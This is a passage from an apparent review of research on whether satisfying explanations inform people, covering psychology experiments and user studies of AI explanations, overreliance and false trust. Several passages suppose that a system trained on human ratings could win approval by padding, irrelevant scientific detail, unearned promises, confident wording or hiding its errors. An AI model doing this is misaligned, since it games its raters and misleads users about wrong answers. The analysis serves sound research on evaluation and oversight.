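| With or without neuroscience | 0.34 and 0.11 | 0.23 | 54% |
| Long or short | 0.34 and 0.12 | 0.22 | 53% |

The last column is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, assuming the ratings are normally distributed. Ratings of the same kind of explanation vary so much that you can learn very little from a single rating. Averages over many people are much more informative, but they keep any biases that most people share.

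Length and irrelevant neuroscience had independent effects, which add up to about 0.45 points. Good explanations scored 0.71 points higher than restatements, so on average people would still prefer a short, good explanation without neuroscience to a long restatement with it. If a system could write all of these versions and chose the one with the highest average rating, it would choose a good explanation with padding and irrelevant neuroscience. Ratings become a real problem when the system has no good explanation to offer, because padding and neuroscience are then the only ways to raise its score.

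The same paper includes an experiment with 260 people that is closer to how raters compare outputs in AI training. Participants saw a good and a bad explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one, or said that the two were equal. They chose the good one 63.5% of the time when neither explanation mentioned the brain, and 72.0% of the time when both did. When only the bad one mentioned the brain, they chose the good one 51.7% of the time. That is about 12 percentage points lower than when neither did, but still far above the one in three expected from random answers. Undergraduates accounted for most of this drop. One participant dismissed the frontal lobes as "mumbo jumbo", while another said that "brain scans and timing seem more accurate".

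Technical terms made no difference. Explanations that mentioned "fMRI scans" and the "parietal lobe" averaged 0.29, as did those that used only plain terms such as "brain scans", while explanations without any neuroscience averaged −0.03. Banning jargon would therefore not remove this bias. When Väth and colleagues put the irrelevant information in a separate sentence for all 18 items, it still swayed people with less education. Weisberg and colleagues had earlier suspected that a separate sentence might help, because the effect was weak for the one item that had one and several participants noticed that the sentence was irrelevant.

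### Other features that please people

The preference for explanations with irrelevant neuroscience may be part of a wider preference for details from more basic sciences. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) wrote explanations in six sciences and added irrelevant details from the next more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation from biology. People rated the explanations with these details higher across the sciences, although the effect was somewhat stronger when neuroscience was added to psychology. In a later experiment, described below, such details raised satisfaction by 0.10 standard deviations, while replacing a bad explanation with a good one raised it by 0.46.

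People have some reason to prefer explanations that refer to a more basic science. In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018), 82 people chose which methods could help scientists answer questions from five sciences. They mostly chose methods from the same science or the next more basic one, which is roughly what scientists do. Real explanations often describe how smaller parts produce a larger effect, so someone who has met many of them might reasonably expect another explanation that mentions smaller parts to be good too. That expectation is wrong when the writer mentions the parts without using them to explain anything.

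A label can also make an explanation more appealing without adding information. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) described a man called Randy who imitates other people's actions and obeys their commands. People preferred to hear that Randy has "Depathapy", a tendency to imitate and obey, over hearing only that he has a tendency to imitate and obey. The researchers invented the name, but people infer from a name that somebody has identified a cause, and this inference accounts for most of the preference. In ordinary life the inference is often correct, because doctors tend to study conditions before naming them.

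Weisberg and colleagues list several more preferences from earlier research. People like explanations that cite more causes. They also like explanations that appeal to a purpose, even for natural phenomena that have none (for example, that it rains so that plants can grow). Eriksson found that people rated abstracts of biology and social science papers higher when he added meaningless mathematics. Gwynne and Lombrozo (2010) reported that people remember purpose-based explanations especially well, which would be a problem for anyone who uses memory to measure whether an explanation informed people.

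Tautologies are different, because people don't seem to like them. The bad explanations in these experiments were mostly tautologies, and their ratings averaged −0.28 in the original study, −0.13 in the study of length and 0.20 in the online replication, all close to the neutral midpoint of a scale that goes down to −3. So people rate circular explanations lower than real ones, but rarely as low as their lack of content would justify.

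Evidence on whether people prefer simple explanations is mixed. When researchers vary the structure of an explanation, for example by offering one cause or two for the same symptoms, people usually prefer the simpler one. When researchers instead ask people how complex an explanation seems, the ones that seem more complex tend to be more satisfying. This may be because people call an explanation complex when it contains a lot of information. Lim and Oppenheimer suggest another reason, that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. If so, a system trained on ratings might learn to give a simple cause for an event that looks simple, regardless of what caused it.

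### Do people learn from the explanations they like?

A rating experiment can show that a useless sentence raises satisfaction, but not whether satisfying explanations generally teach people more. Liquin and Lombrozo (2022) ran five studies on this question in *Motivated to learn*, which contrasts two views. If satisfaction is *aligned* with learning, people feel satisfied because an explanation has taught them something useful. If it is a *brute* motivation, it rewards people for seeking explanations, but more satisfying explanations do not teach more. They compare satisfaction to appetite. We might crave the most nutritious foods, or our cravings might keep us well fed by making us eat, even if the foods we crave aren't especially nutritious.

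The coefficients below are in standard deviations. A coefficient of 0.3 means that when somebody gave an explanation a learning score one standard deviation higher, their satisfaction tended to be 0.3 standard deviations higher.

| Study | People | Feeling of learning and satisfaction | Tested learning and satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 184 | 0.13 for learning something new, 0.31 for how much there was to learn | No test |
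| 2 | 396 | 0.31 for learning something new | −0.04 (multiple choice) |
| 3 | 320 | Not asked | 0.06 (multiple choice), 0.12 (recall) |
| 4 | 525 | 0.55 | 0.08 (recall of good explanations), −0.03 (recall of bad ones) |

In Study 1, each participant rated how satisfying they found four answers from a children's fact book, to questions such as why some stars explode. They also rated whether each answer taught them something new, how much there was to learn from it and how useful it would be. All three ratings predicted satisfaction. Participants also rated the answers on qualities that philosophers associate with good explanations. Of these, a sense that the answer revealed a general pattern predicted satisfaction (0.15), but simplicity and breadth did not once the other ratings were taken into account.

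Study 2 used explanations from introductory textbooks, and each participant read one. Perceived learning and usefulness again predicted satisfaction, both with coefficients above 0.3. Participants then answered four multiple-choice questions, two about the explanation itself and two about irrelevant details, such as the order in which the text presented its information. Their scores predicted neither their satisfaction nor how much they thought they had learned. This suggests that satisfaction did not reflect actual learning because people misjudged how much they had learned.

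The test was crude, with only four questions, of which participants got 60% right. Liquin and Lombrozo also didn't test people before the reading, so some may have already known the answers. In Study 3 they added a harder test, in which participants wrote down each explanation as if telling it to somebody else. Software measured how similar each version was to the original, and an independent coder's ratings of understanding agreed moderately well with the software's scores. This time people were more satisfied with the explanations they recalled better, but the coefficient was only 0.12. Satisfaction ratings for explanations that people had entirely forgotten were just 0.56 points lower on a seven-point scale.

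Weak correlations like these are unsurprising for textbook explanations, because authors and editors had already selected them for being clear and informative. Such selection weakens the correlations, as it did in the toy model. A fairer test has to include bad explanations.

In Study 4, participants read good and circular explanations from the materials of Hopkins and colleagues, some with irrelevant details from a more basic science and some without. Recall predicted satisfaction among the good explanations (coefficient 0.08) but not among the circular ones (−0.03). Among all the explanations without irrelevant details, both good and circular, the coefficient was 0.04, which is consistent with zero.

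Average ratings can still pick out the better kind of explanation even when individual ratings barely correlate with recall. Good explanations were 0.46 standard deviations more satisfying than bad ones, and people recalled them 0.23 standard deviations better. Differences of this size between two equally large groups would produce an overall correlation of only about 0.03, because ratings and recall vary so much for other reasons.

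Liquin and Lombrozo found that irrelevant details in an explanation raised satisfaction by 0.10 standard deviations and the feeling of having learned something relevant by 0.17. The details did not improve recall, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect on recall over some effect by about 28 to 1. In a statistical analysis, the feeling of learning accounted for the whole effect of the details on satisfaction.

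Suppose a system chose the most satisfying of 100 explanations under these conditions. If we roughly treat the coefficients as correlations and assume normal distributions, the chosen explanation would be about 0.3 standard deviations better than average for recall (2.51 × 0.12) and about 1.4 standard deviations better for the feeling of having learned (2.51 × 0.55). Selecting this way would still do some good, but readers would feel much better informed than they were.

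### Testing cause and effect

The earlier studies had shown only that satisfaction was correlated with the feeling of learning. In Study 5, Liquin and Lombrozo tried to change the feeling of learning and see whether satisfaction changed too. They gave 204 people a fake assessment that supposedly predicted which explanations each person would learn most from. Participants then read ten explanations from the children's fact book, five randomly labeled "high learning" and five "low learning".

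People believed they had learned 0.22 standard deviations more from explanations labelled "high learning", and found them 0.24 standard deviations more satisfying. The label had no detectable effect on a control question about how much the explanation reminded them of a film or television programme, so they weren't just rating the labelled explanations higher on every question. The effect was larger among people who thought the assessment had worked well for them.

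About half of the participants were instead told that the fake assessment predicted satisfaction, and for them a "high satisfaction" label raised perceived learning by 0.29. It seems that either each feeling increases the other or people barely distinguish between them. This makes the statistical result from Study 4 less certain, because that kind of analysis assumes that causation runs in only one direction.

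In Study 4, a random label changed satisfaction more than twice as much as the irrelevant scientific details did, even though the label didn't change the explanation itself. An AI system could try something similar without a fake assessment, by first promising that the reader will find the explanation especially illuminating. These studies didn't test such a promise, and readers may trust it less than an assessment from researchers.

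Liquin and Lombrozo call their conclusion *imperfectly aligned motivation*. They argue that satisfaction steers people towards explanations that seem to teach them something relevant and useful. People learn from these explanations when that impression is correct, but find them satisfying even when it is wrong. On this account, satisfaction guides learning about as well as people's limited insight into their own minds allows.

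This reading of the results is reasonable, but it may understate or overstate how informative the explanations were, because none of the studies tested people on new cases. A person could recite the explanation of the seasons and fail to predict when summer comes in Australia, or forget the wording and predict it correctly. People can also remember a false explanation perfectly, as Liquin and Lombrozo point out, and would then do well on a recall test while knowing less than before.

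### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate how well they understand things that nobody has just explained to them. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how the devices work, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower because people discovered gaps they had not noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was stronger for devices and natural phenomena than for simple facts, such as the names of capital cities, where people can tell at once whether they know the answer.

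Later researchers found that people have the same illusion about political policies. They think they know how a policy would work until someone asks them to explain it.

Judges under the illusion of explanatory depth may see no need to question an explanation because they think they already understand the subject. They may also mistake reading a smooth explanation for understanding it, since no task forces them to notice the missing steps. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, writing out a mechanism made people more realistic about what they knew, so judges who had to restate an explanation before rating it might be less satisfied with an empty one. That would need a separate test, because the original experiments had people rate their own understanding rather than somebody else's explanation.

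### What is the feeling for?

In *Explanation as orgasm and the drive for causal knowledge* (2000), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik compared the satisfaction of an explanation to orgasm. Sexual pleasure evolved because it leads to reproduction, even though much sex doesn't lead to it. She argued that the pleasure of explanation similarly drives people, above all children, to figure out how the world works. It can serve this purpose over a lifetime even if many satisfying explanations are false.

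In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher of science J. D. Trout argued that the feeling of understanding often comes from overconfidence and from hindsight bias, the tendency to think that one knew the answer all along. In his view, an explanation is good because it is accurate, and the feeling of understanding is not evidence of accuracy. Astronomers, for example, were satisfied for centuries with explanations that put the earth at the center of the universe.

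The experiments fit neither view perfectly. Trout is right that perceived learning can rise while tested learning does not. But people rated good explanations above restatements in every rating study above, which they would not have done if the feeling carried no information at all. Gopnik's view is easily consistent with these results because it only requires the drive to be useful on the whole, so it offers little reassurance about any particular explanation.

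In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that we use a sense of clarity to decide when to stop thinking about something, since we can't investigate everything forever. Someone who wants to prevent further questions can exploit this by offering an account that feels exceptionally clear, such as a conspiracy theory that explains every event by the same hidden plot. This is more dangerous than a single false belief, because the person who accepts the account also stops looking for evidence that would correct it.

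In Liquin and Lombrozo's Study 2, people were less curious about a question after reading an answer, but more satisfying answers did not reduce their curiosity more. People who were more satisfied were also more curious about related questions (0.32) and unrelated ones (0.17). This counts against the idea that satisfaction stops people from inquiring further, at least for textbook science. However, people only rated their curiosity and did not have to spend time on a follow-up question. The explanations were also honest attempts to teach, while Nguyen's argument is about accounts designed to feel complete.

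### Can selective satisfaction make people better learners?

People may well be effective learners because they are picky about explanations. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a way to choose which questions to pursue and which answers to keep. They are more curious about a question when they expect to learn something useful from the answer, and Liquin and Lombrozo found that these expectations mostly matched what people later felt they had learned. Looking for a satisfying explanation also means looking for a cause or a general pattern, which people often need to predict the next case.

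Liquin and Lombrozo speculate that even the mistakes may be useful. An irrelevant brain region may work as a placeholder, which doesn't explain anything yet but gives a curious reader a name to look up. They also draw on reinforcement learning, where a learner that always takes the option that looks best can miss better ones, so it helps to explore occasionally. Similarly, a person who only wanted immediately useful explanations might never begin a subject that takes years to become useful. Their studies did not test these ideas.

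This defence depends on where the explanations come from. Names usually indicate known causes, and details about smaller parts usually describe real mechanisms, as long as most writers include them for those reasons. If a system earns higher ratings by adding names and details, they will appear whether or not there is a mechanism behind them. People's preferences could then become much worse guides without changing, just as a taste for sweetness helped people find ripe fruit but became less reliable once companies could put sugar in anything. None of the experiments above measured this, since their explanations came from textbooks, fact books and researchers, and nobody had selected them over many rounds to please the participants.

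### Which biases work on everyone?

A developer who collects ratings can average over many judges, but that leaves the tastes that most of them share. Hiring experts may remove some of those. Novices rate explanations higher when they include irrelevant neuroscience, but neuroscientists seem to rate them lower, so a system that learned from neuroscientists' ratings would probably learn to leave it out. A single course may not be enough training, since the 22 neuroscience students in the original experiments still preferred explanations with irrelevant neuroscience. It is also unclear whether expertise helps in other subjects, since a neuroscientist is a novice when rating an explanation in economics.

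Studies conflict on how well experts tell good explanations from bad ones. Väth and colleagues expected experts to separate the two more sharply than novices do, but found no significant difference, and some experienced academics gave restatements a +2 or +3. They also cite a 2019 study by Hopkins and colleagues in which experts gave good explanations an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66, about three times the gap that Väth and colleagues found. Hiring experts may therefore help a lot, but a developer would be wise to test them first on a few explanations known to be empty.

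A preference for longer explanations is more likely to be a bias that nearly everyone has. Both undergraduates and online workers rated longer explanations higher, with no sign of a difference between the groups. But Weisberg and colleagues did not test experts, who may well be less tolerant of padding. Experts are still subject to the illusion of explanatory depth. Fisher and Keil (2016) found that they can overestimate how well they can explain topics in their own specialised field, so even there an expert's sense of having understood something needs checking.

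All judges probably like explanations that agree with what they already believe, but their beliefs differ, so a system can't exploit this with one stock sentence, as it can with padding. It has to learn what most judges believe, or work out from the conversation what the particular judge believes and write the explanation to match.

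## User studies of explanations given by AI systems

People who read an AI system's explanation often have to decide whether to accept the answer that comes with it. Researchers can count how many right and wrong answers people accept, which is a test of informativeness that the psychology experiments lacked. They call accepting wrong answers *overreliance*. In the studies below, researchers changed the explanation but not the model, so the results are evidence about readers and only weak evidence about what a model learns when developers train it to win approval.

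### Ratings of right and wrong answers

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with an AI system more often, whether or not it was right. Si, Goyal and colleagues found much the same in 2023, when people used a language model's explanations to check facts. Their study had 16 people in each condition.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, in which 308 people gave ratings as well as answers. The researchers took two-choice factual questions from children's books and kept the 12 that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. Each participant answered eight of them with help from an invented AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. ChatGPT wrote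 the explanations after the researchers told it which answer to defend. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether the response offered a good justification for its answer.

| Shown with Theta's answer | Rating, right answers | Rating, wrong answers | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.58 | 2.81 | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
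| Explanation | 5.52 | 5.51 | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 4.45 | 3.90 | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 5.99 | 5.44 | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

An explanation on its own roughly doubled the rating equally for right and wrong answers, so the ratings gave no indication of which answers were true. When readers also had links, they rated right answers about half a point higher than wrong ones. They clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time, so this gap might be larger if people used the links more.

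Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. Participants could write a question or say that they were satisfied. When Theta gave only an answer, 71% wrote a question if the answer was right and 65% if it was wrong. When Theta also gave an explanation, 28% did in both cases. This result fits Nguyen's worry about clarity better than Liquin and Lombrozo's curiosity ratings did. It also shows whether people acted on their curiosity, although Theta never replied to their questions.

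The rise in average accuracy from 44.5% to 47.7% is small but meaningful, because Theta was wrong half the time. Suppose an empty message made people agree with an AI system 10 percentage points more often, whatever the system answered. If the system were right 90% of the time, people's accuracy would rise by 8 points and the message would look informative, but if it were right half the time, their accuracy wouldn't change. In Kim's experiment, agreement rose by 11.0 points on right answers and by 4.6 on wrong ones, so the explanations may have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones a little better. Agreement with wrong answers may also have risen less because it was already at 78% and had less room to rise.

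More persuasive writing doesn't seem to widen that gap. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations of varying persuasiveness appeared to make people rely more on an AI system's predictions, without meaningfully improving the accuracy of people's decisions or how well their confidence matched that accuracy. People also took longer to decide. The paper cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, in which explanations based on features or rules often helped people no more than the AI system's prediction alone.

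### Answers that readers can't check

Kim's participants could catch some of Theta's mistakes by opening a link or noticing a contradiction. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, looked for readers who would have little besides the explanation to rely on. They recruited high school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. These readers know basic concepts, such as what an integral is, but usually can't solve problems at that level.

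DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long intermediate reasoning before it answers, supplied the answers. Each participant judged eight of them, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Four of the problems were the same for everybody, and the software drew the other four at random. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone
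- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace, meaning the intermediate text
- the answer with a summary of that trace, which GPT-4o-mini wrote
- the answer with a one-sided explanation by another model, DeepSeek V3, which had instructions to explain why the answer was correct
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which V3 gave up to 250 words of reasons why the answer might be correct and up to 250 why it might not

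After each judgment, everyone who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

| Shown with the answer | Found it helpful | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not asked | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
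| Summary of trace | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

(*False trust* is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The paper's tables disagree by a point or so on some of these rates.)

In this study, satisfaction was a poor guide to faithfulness. Readers found the one-sided explanation helpful most often, and they also accepted the most wrong answers with it. V3 wrote that explanation from only the problem and R1's answer, so it had no information about how R1 reached the answer. R1 generated the trace while working toward its answer, although other researchers have found that such traces don't always reflect what the model is doing. Yet in 83% of responses, readers said V3's explanation showed how the model reached its answer, compared with only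 56.5% for the trace.

According to Palod and colleagues, people in a study by Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as responses with genuine ones when they saw each response on its own. People might spot an unfaithful explanation more easily when they compare responses side by side, as in AI training.

The published percentages also imply that the AI's answer was right 51% of the time when readers found a one-sided explanation helpful and 47% of the time when they didn't. The figures are 53% and 43% for two-sided explanations, 52% and 47% for summaries, and 55% and 44% for traces. Chance could produce gaps of this size, so finding an explanation helpful was weak evidence at best that the answer was right. Readers still relied heavily on whether an explanation seemed helpful, accepting 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and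 36% of those whose traces they didn't.

### Did the explanations create false trust?

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and raise false trust, and that only the two-sided explanation helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their own numbers don't support these conclusions very well.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, when readers saw no explanation. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, readers without an explanation would accept about 60 right ones and 54 wrong ones, while readers with a one-sided explanation would accept about 74 and 58. Readers with the one-sided explanation accept more wrong answers, but their false trust is lower because they accept many more right ones. In a footnote, Palod and colleagues attribute the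 47.3% to the readers' limited knowledge. But they recruited the same kind of reader for every condition, so limited knowledge can't account for the difference between conditions.

Accuracy was also lowest without an explanation, at 53.8%, and rose to 58.3% with one-sided explanations. Because half the answers were wrong, greater trust alone would not have changed accuracy, so the rise suggests that readers learned something from the explanations. Raw traces and the two-sided explanation both gave 60.4% accuracy, and readers with summaries accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than readers given no explanation.

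The result that does favour the paper's argument is that people accepted more wrong answers with a one-sided explanation (58.0%) than with none (54.2%). In each condition, 25 people judged four wrong answers each, which gives 100 judgments. If we treat these judgments as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 3.8-point rise runs from about −10 to +18. The difference between one-sided and two-sided explanations is larger, at 11.1 points, but its interval also includes zero, running from about −3 to +25. Each person's four judgments probably resemble one another, which would make the intervals wider. A study would need roughly 80 people per condition to have a good chance of detecting an 11-point difference.

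Readers rated one-sided explanations as more helpful than traces by 26.5 points, a gap far too large to be due to chance. One-sided explanations probably also made readers accept more right answers, with an interval for the increase of about 1 to 27 points. It is still uncertain whether any kind of explanation improved accuracy, because even the 6.6-point gain from traces and two-sided explanations has an interval that includes zero.

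### When is it worth giving the case against?

If the two-sided result is real, most of the change from one-sided explanations was added caution. Readers' acceptance of wrong answers fell by 11.1 points, but their acceptance of right answers also fell, by 6.3 points. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which several interventions likewise reduced overreliance without improving people's ability to rely on AI advice at the right times.

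Whether caution improves readers' judgments depends on how often the AI system is wrong. If acceptance rates stay as they were in the study, two-sided explanations lead to more correct judgments as long as the system is right less than about 64% of the time. If the system is right 90% of the time, readers would judge correctly 66% of the time with two-sided explanations and 71% with one-sided ones. They would be correct 90% of the time if they accepted every answer. A hospital might still prefer two-sided explanations if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

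The two-sided texts might do more than make readers cautious. In the paper's example, R1 has correctly evaluated an integral. The case against the answer lists mistakes that somebody could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but none that R1 made. A reader could reasonably take such a weak case as a sign that the answer is right. When the answer is wrong, V3 may be able to point to an actual mistake. The arrangement resembles a debate between AI systems, except that one model writes both sides.

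The effect of an explanation also seems to depend on how much the reader already knows. Participants who said they knew the answer to a problem judged 80% of answers correctly with no explanation and 61.5% with a two-sided explanation. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem judged 46.7% correctly with no explanation, 56.7% with a two-sided one and 58.9% with a raw trace. These groups are small, but a drop among people who know the subject is plausible, because reading a list of possible objections can lead someone to abandon a correct view.

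### Predicting the AI system's next answer

Simulatability tests ask people to predict an AI system's answers, which measures what they learned about the system, whereas asking them to accept or reject an answer measures what they learned about the problem. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a simulatability test with 28 volunteers. Each participant saw a yes-or-no question, the answer that a "robot" (GPT-4) had given, and a related follow-up question. They predicted how the robot would answer the follow-up and said how confident they were. In a second phase, they also saw the robot's explanation of its first answer.

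Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. With samples of this size, chance alone could easily produce that difference in accuracy. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate what a model will do, but note that their sample is too small to detect small effects reliably. Some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the material a second time, since no group did so without an explanation.

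The participants' notes show how an explanation could help or mislead. Some explanations gave a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question. One mentioned a programme that provides free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used it to predict the robot's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers to people with more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the robot would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a case where a plausible detail distracted someone from what determined the answer.

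The robot's answers were hardest to predict when the follow-up question reversed an assumption of the original. Participants predicted 36% of these answers correctly without an explanation and 40% with one, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. The explanations often didn't mention the condition that had changed. Participants did much better when the follow-up added background facts to the original question, predicting 76% correctly without an explanation and 82% with one. The study had 100 predictions for each type of follow-up, too few to tell whether explanations help more with some types than with others.

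Hong and Roth also used language models as listeners, and the models seemed to gain far more than people did. On average, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger model's by about 15. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models also read explanations from two other systems and could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from declining less often. The model's predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time. A developer who used a model in place of human listeners could therefore greatly overestimate how much people learn.

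### Studies that measure only how people feel

Many studies of AI explanations don't test listeners. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) studied charts that show which factors influenced a model's prediction. One chart highlighted the part of a circuit board that had led a model to predict a defect. The 128 participants looked at seven such charts, once without and once with a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. Each time, they rated their agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" and with another saying that they trusted its prediction.

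With the text, perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and perceived trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both increases are well beyond chance. Only 75 participants passed all the attention checks, but their gains were slightly larger. An earlier sample of 63 people reported 0.43 points more understanding with texts by the older GPT-4o, so the effect doesn't depend on the latest model.

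Truss and colleagues point out that their results don't show whether the texts improved understanding or only gave an illusion of it. They could have tested this. For the chart showing how a model predicted bike rentals, for example, they could have hidden the text and asked people whether the model would predict more rentals on a warmer day. They could also have included wrong predictions, because the 0.26-point rise in trust is useful for correct predictions but harmful if people also trust wrong ones more.

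The illusion is hard to rule out. Adding a six-part text increased the time people spent on a page by only 5%, which isn't distinguishable from zero. The text may have made the charts faster to read, or many people may have skimmed it. The prompt also told GPT-5.6 Sol to include any accuracy improvements from the original research, so the text about the circuit board mentions that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a reason to trust the heatmap, but it doesn't explain how the model works. Perceived understanding rose most for this chart (0.53 points), though it was also one of the charts that people had found hardest to understand without the text.

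Studies that measure both users' feelings and their performance often find that feelings improve but performance does not. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 students visual puzzles in which they had to choose the missing panel of a grid of shapes. Students first answered alone. They then saw the AI system's answer, followed by its explanation, and could change their own answer after each.

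| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The system's answer made students more accurate, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it did not improve their accuracy. A researcher who had asked only about confidence would have wrongly credited the explanation with helping them.

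*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that, as in the psychology experiments, longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Wording also affected people's confidence, which was lowest when an explanation began with something like "I am not sure" and highest when the language was certain. So a model could give readers useful information by expressing doubt about the answers it is likely to get wrong. If raters prefer confident explanations, training on ratings might remove that information.

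Listeners' own behavior also affects how informed they feel. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measured changes in confidence and in knowledge separately after conversations with a language model. People who asked for help or expressed confusion gained confidence if they also showed a lot of insight in the conversation, but tended to lose it if they showed little. How the model explained things also affected confidence, but according to the paper's subtitle, engagement and efficacy (people's sense that they can handle a subject) "matter more than explanations".

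### When explanations improve decisions

The clearest success comes from another experiment by Cohen and colleagues. Eighty students answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. An AI system gave each student the same answers, six right and four wrong. One group of 20 saw only the answers. The other groups also saw an explanation by ChatGPT-5, an explanation by a human expert, or the probability that the model assigned to each option.

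| Shown with the answer | Accuracy | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Perceived understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% | Not reported |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% | 4.40 |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% | 3.85 |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 3.26 |

ChatGPT-5's explanations made students better at following right answers and at correcting wrong ones. Students who saw them were also the only group to beat the AI system, which got 60% right on its own. The three kinds of support ranked in the same order on perceived understanding as on accuracy, which is good evidence that satisfaction can be a fair guide to how much an explanation helps.

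Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrected errors, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. The 24-point gap in accuracy is large enough to be convincing even with 20 people per group. The result for wrong answers is less certain, because all 20 people read the same four explanations, and four others might have misled them. Even with these explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the AI system's errors.

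The same kind of support helped much less with the visual puzzles. In a separate experiment with 20 people per condition, students who saw an explanation by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected only 16.2% of wrong answers, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people have trouble translating a verbal explanation into shapes and positions, whereas the argument in an LSAT question is already in words. A reader of an LSAT question can compare each step of the explanation with a sentence on the page.

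The other successes also gave people something to check. Truss and colleagues cite experiments by Senoner and colleagues, in which heatmaps improved the work of experts in factory inspection and medical imaging. An inspector can examine the connector that a heatmap highlights. Kim's participants could use both links and contradictions to check Theta's claims. Kim and colleagues noticed that three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included both the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and the figures of 213 million people for Brazil and about 430 million for South America. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. An explanation can therefore protect people by exposing an error, and they would lose this protection if a system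 learned to write more consistent explanations for its wrong answers.

Even when an explanation gives people something to check, they need the knowledge and willingness to check it. Palod's study also showed readers the problems, but most couldn't have found a mistake in the calculus. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people inspect the evidence behind the sources they get. It also cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations led people to use AI support more efficiently. Checking can't fully explain the LSAT result either, because the experts' explanations were also in words but helped much less than ChatGPT-5's.

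People may not enjoy the effort of checking an explanation. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, argue that explanations should make people think further, and that explanations that support learning don't necessarily satisfy. They add that writing an explanation can teach people more than receiving one. Their position paper reports no experiment, but the argument implies that people could give lower ratings to explanations that require more thought.

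### Would ratings pick the best kind of explanation?

For each experiment, the table compares performance under the kind of support people rated highest with the best performance under any kind of support.

| Experiment | Highest-rated support | Accuracy with it | Best accuracy | Wrong answers avoided with it | Most wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation and sources | 51.5% | 52.6% (sources alone) | 23.1% | 31.8% (sources alone) |
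| Palod and colleagues | One-sided explanation | 58.3% | 60.4% (two-sided, trace) | 42.0% | 53.1% (two-sided) |
| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles | Probabilities | 60.5% | 60.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 72.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |

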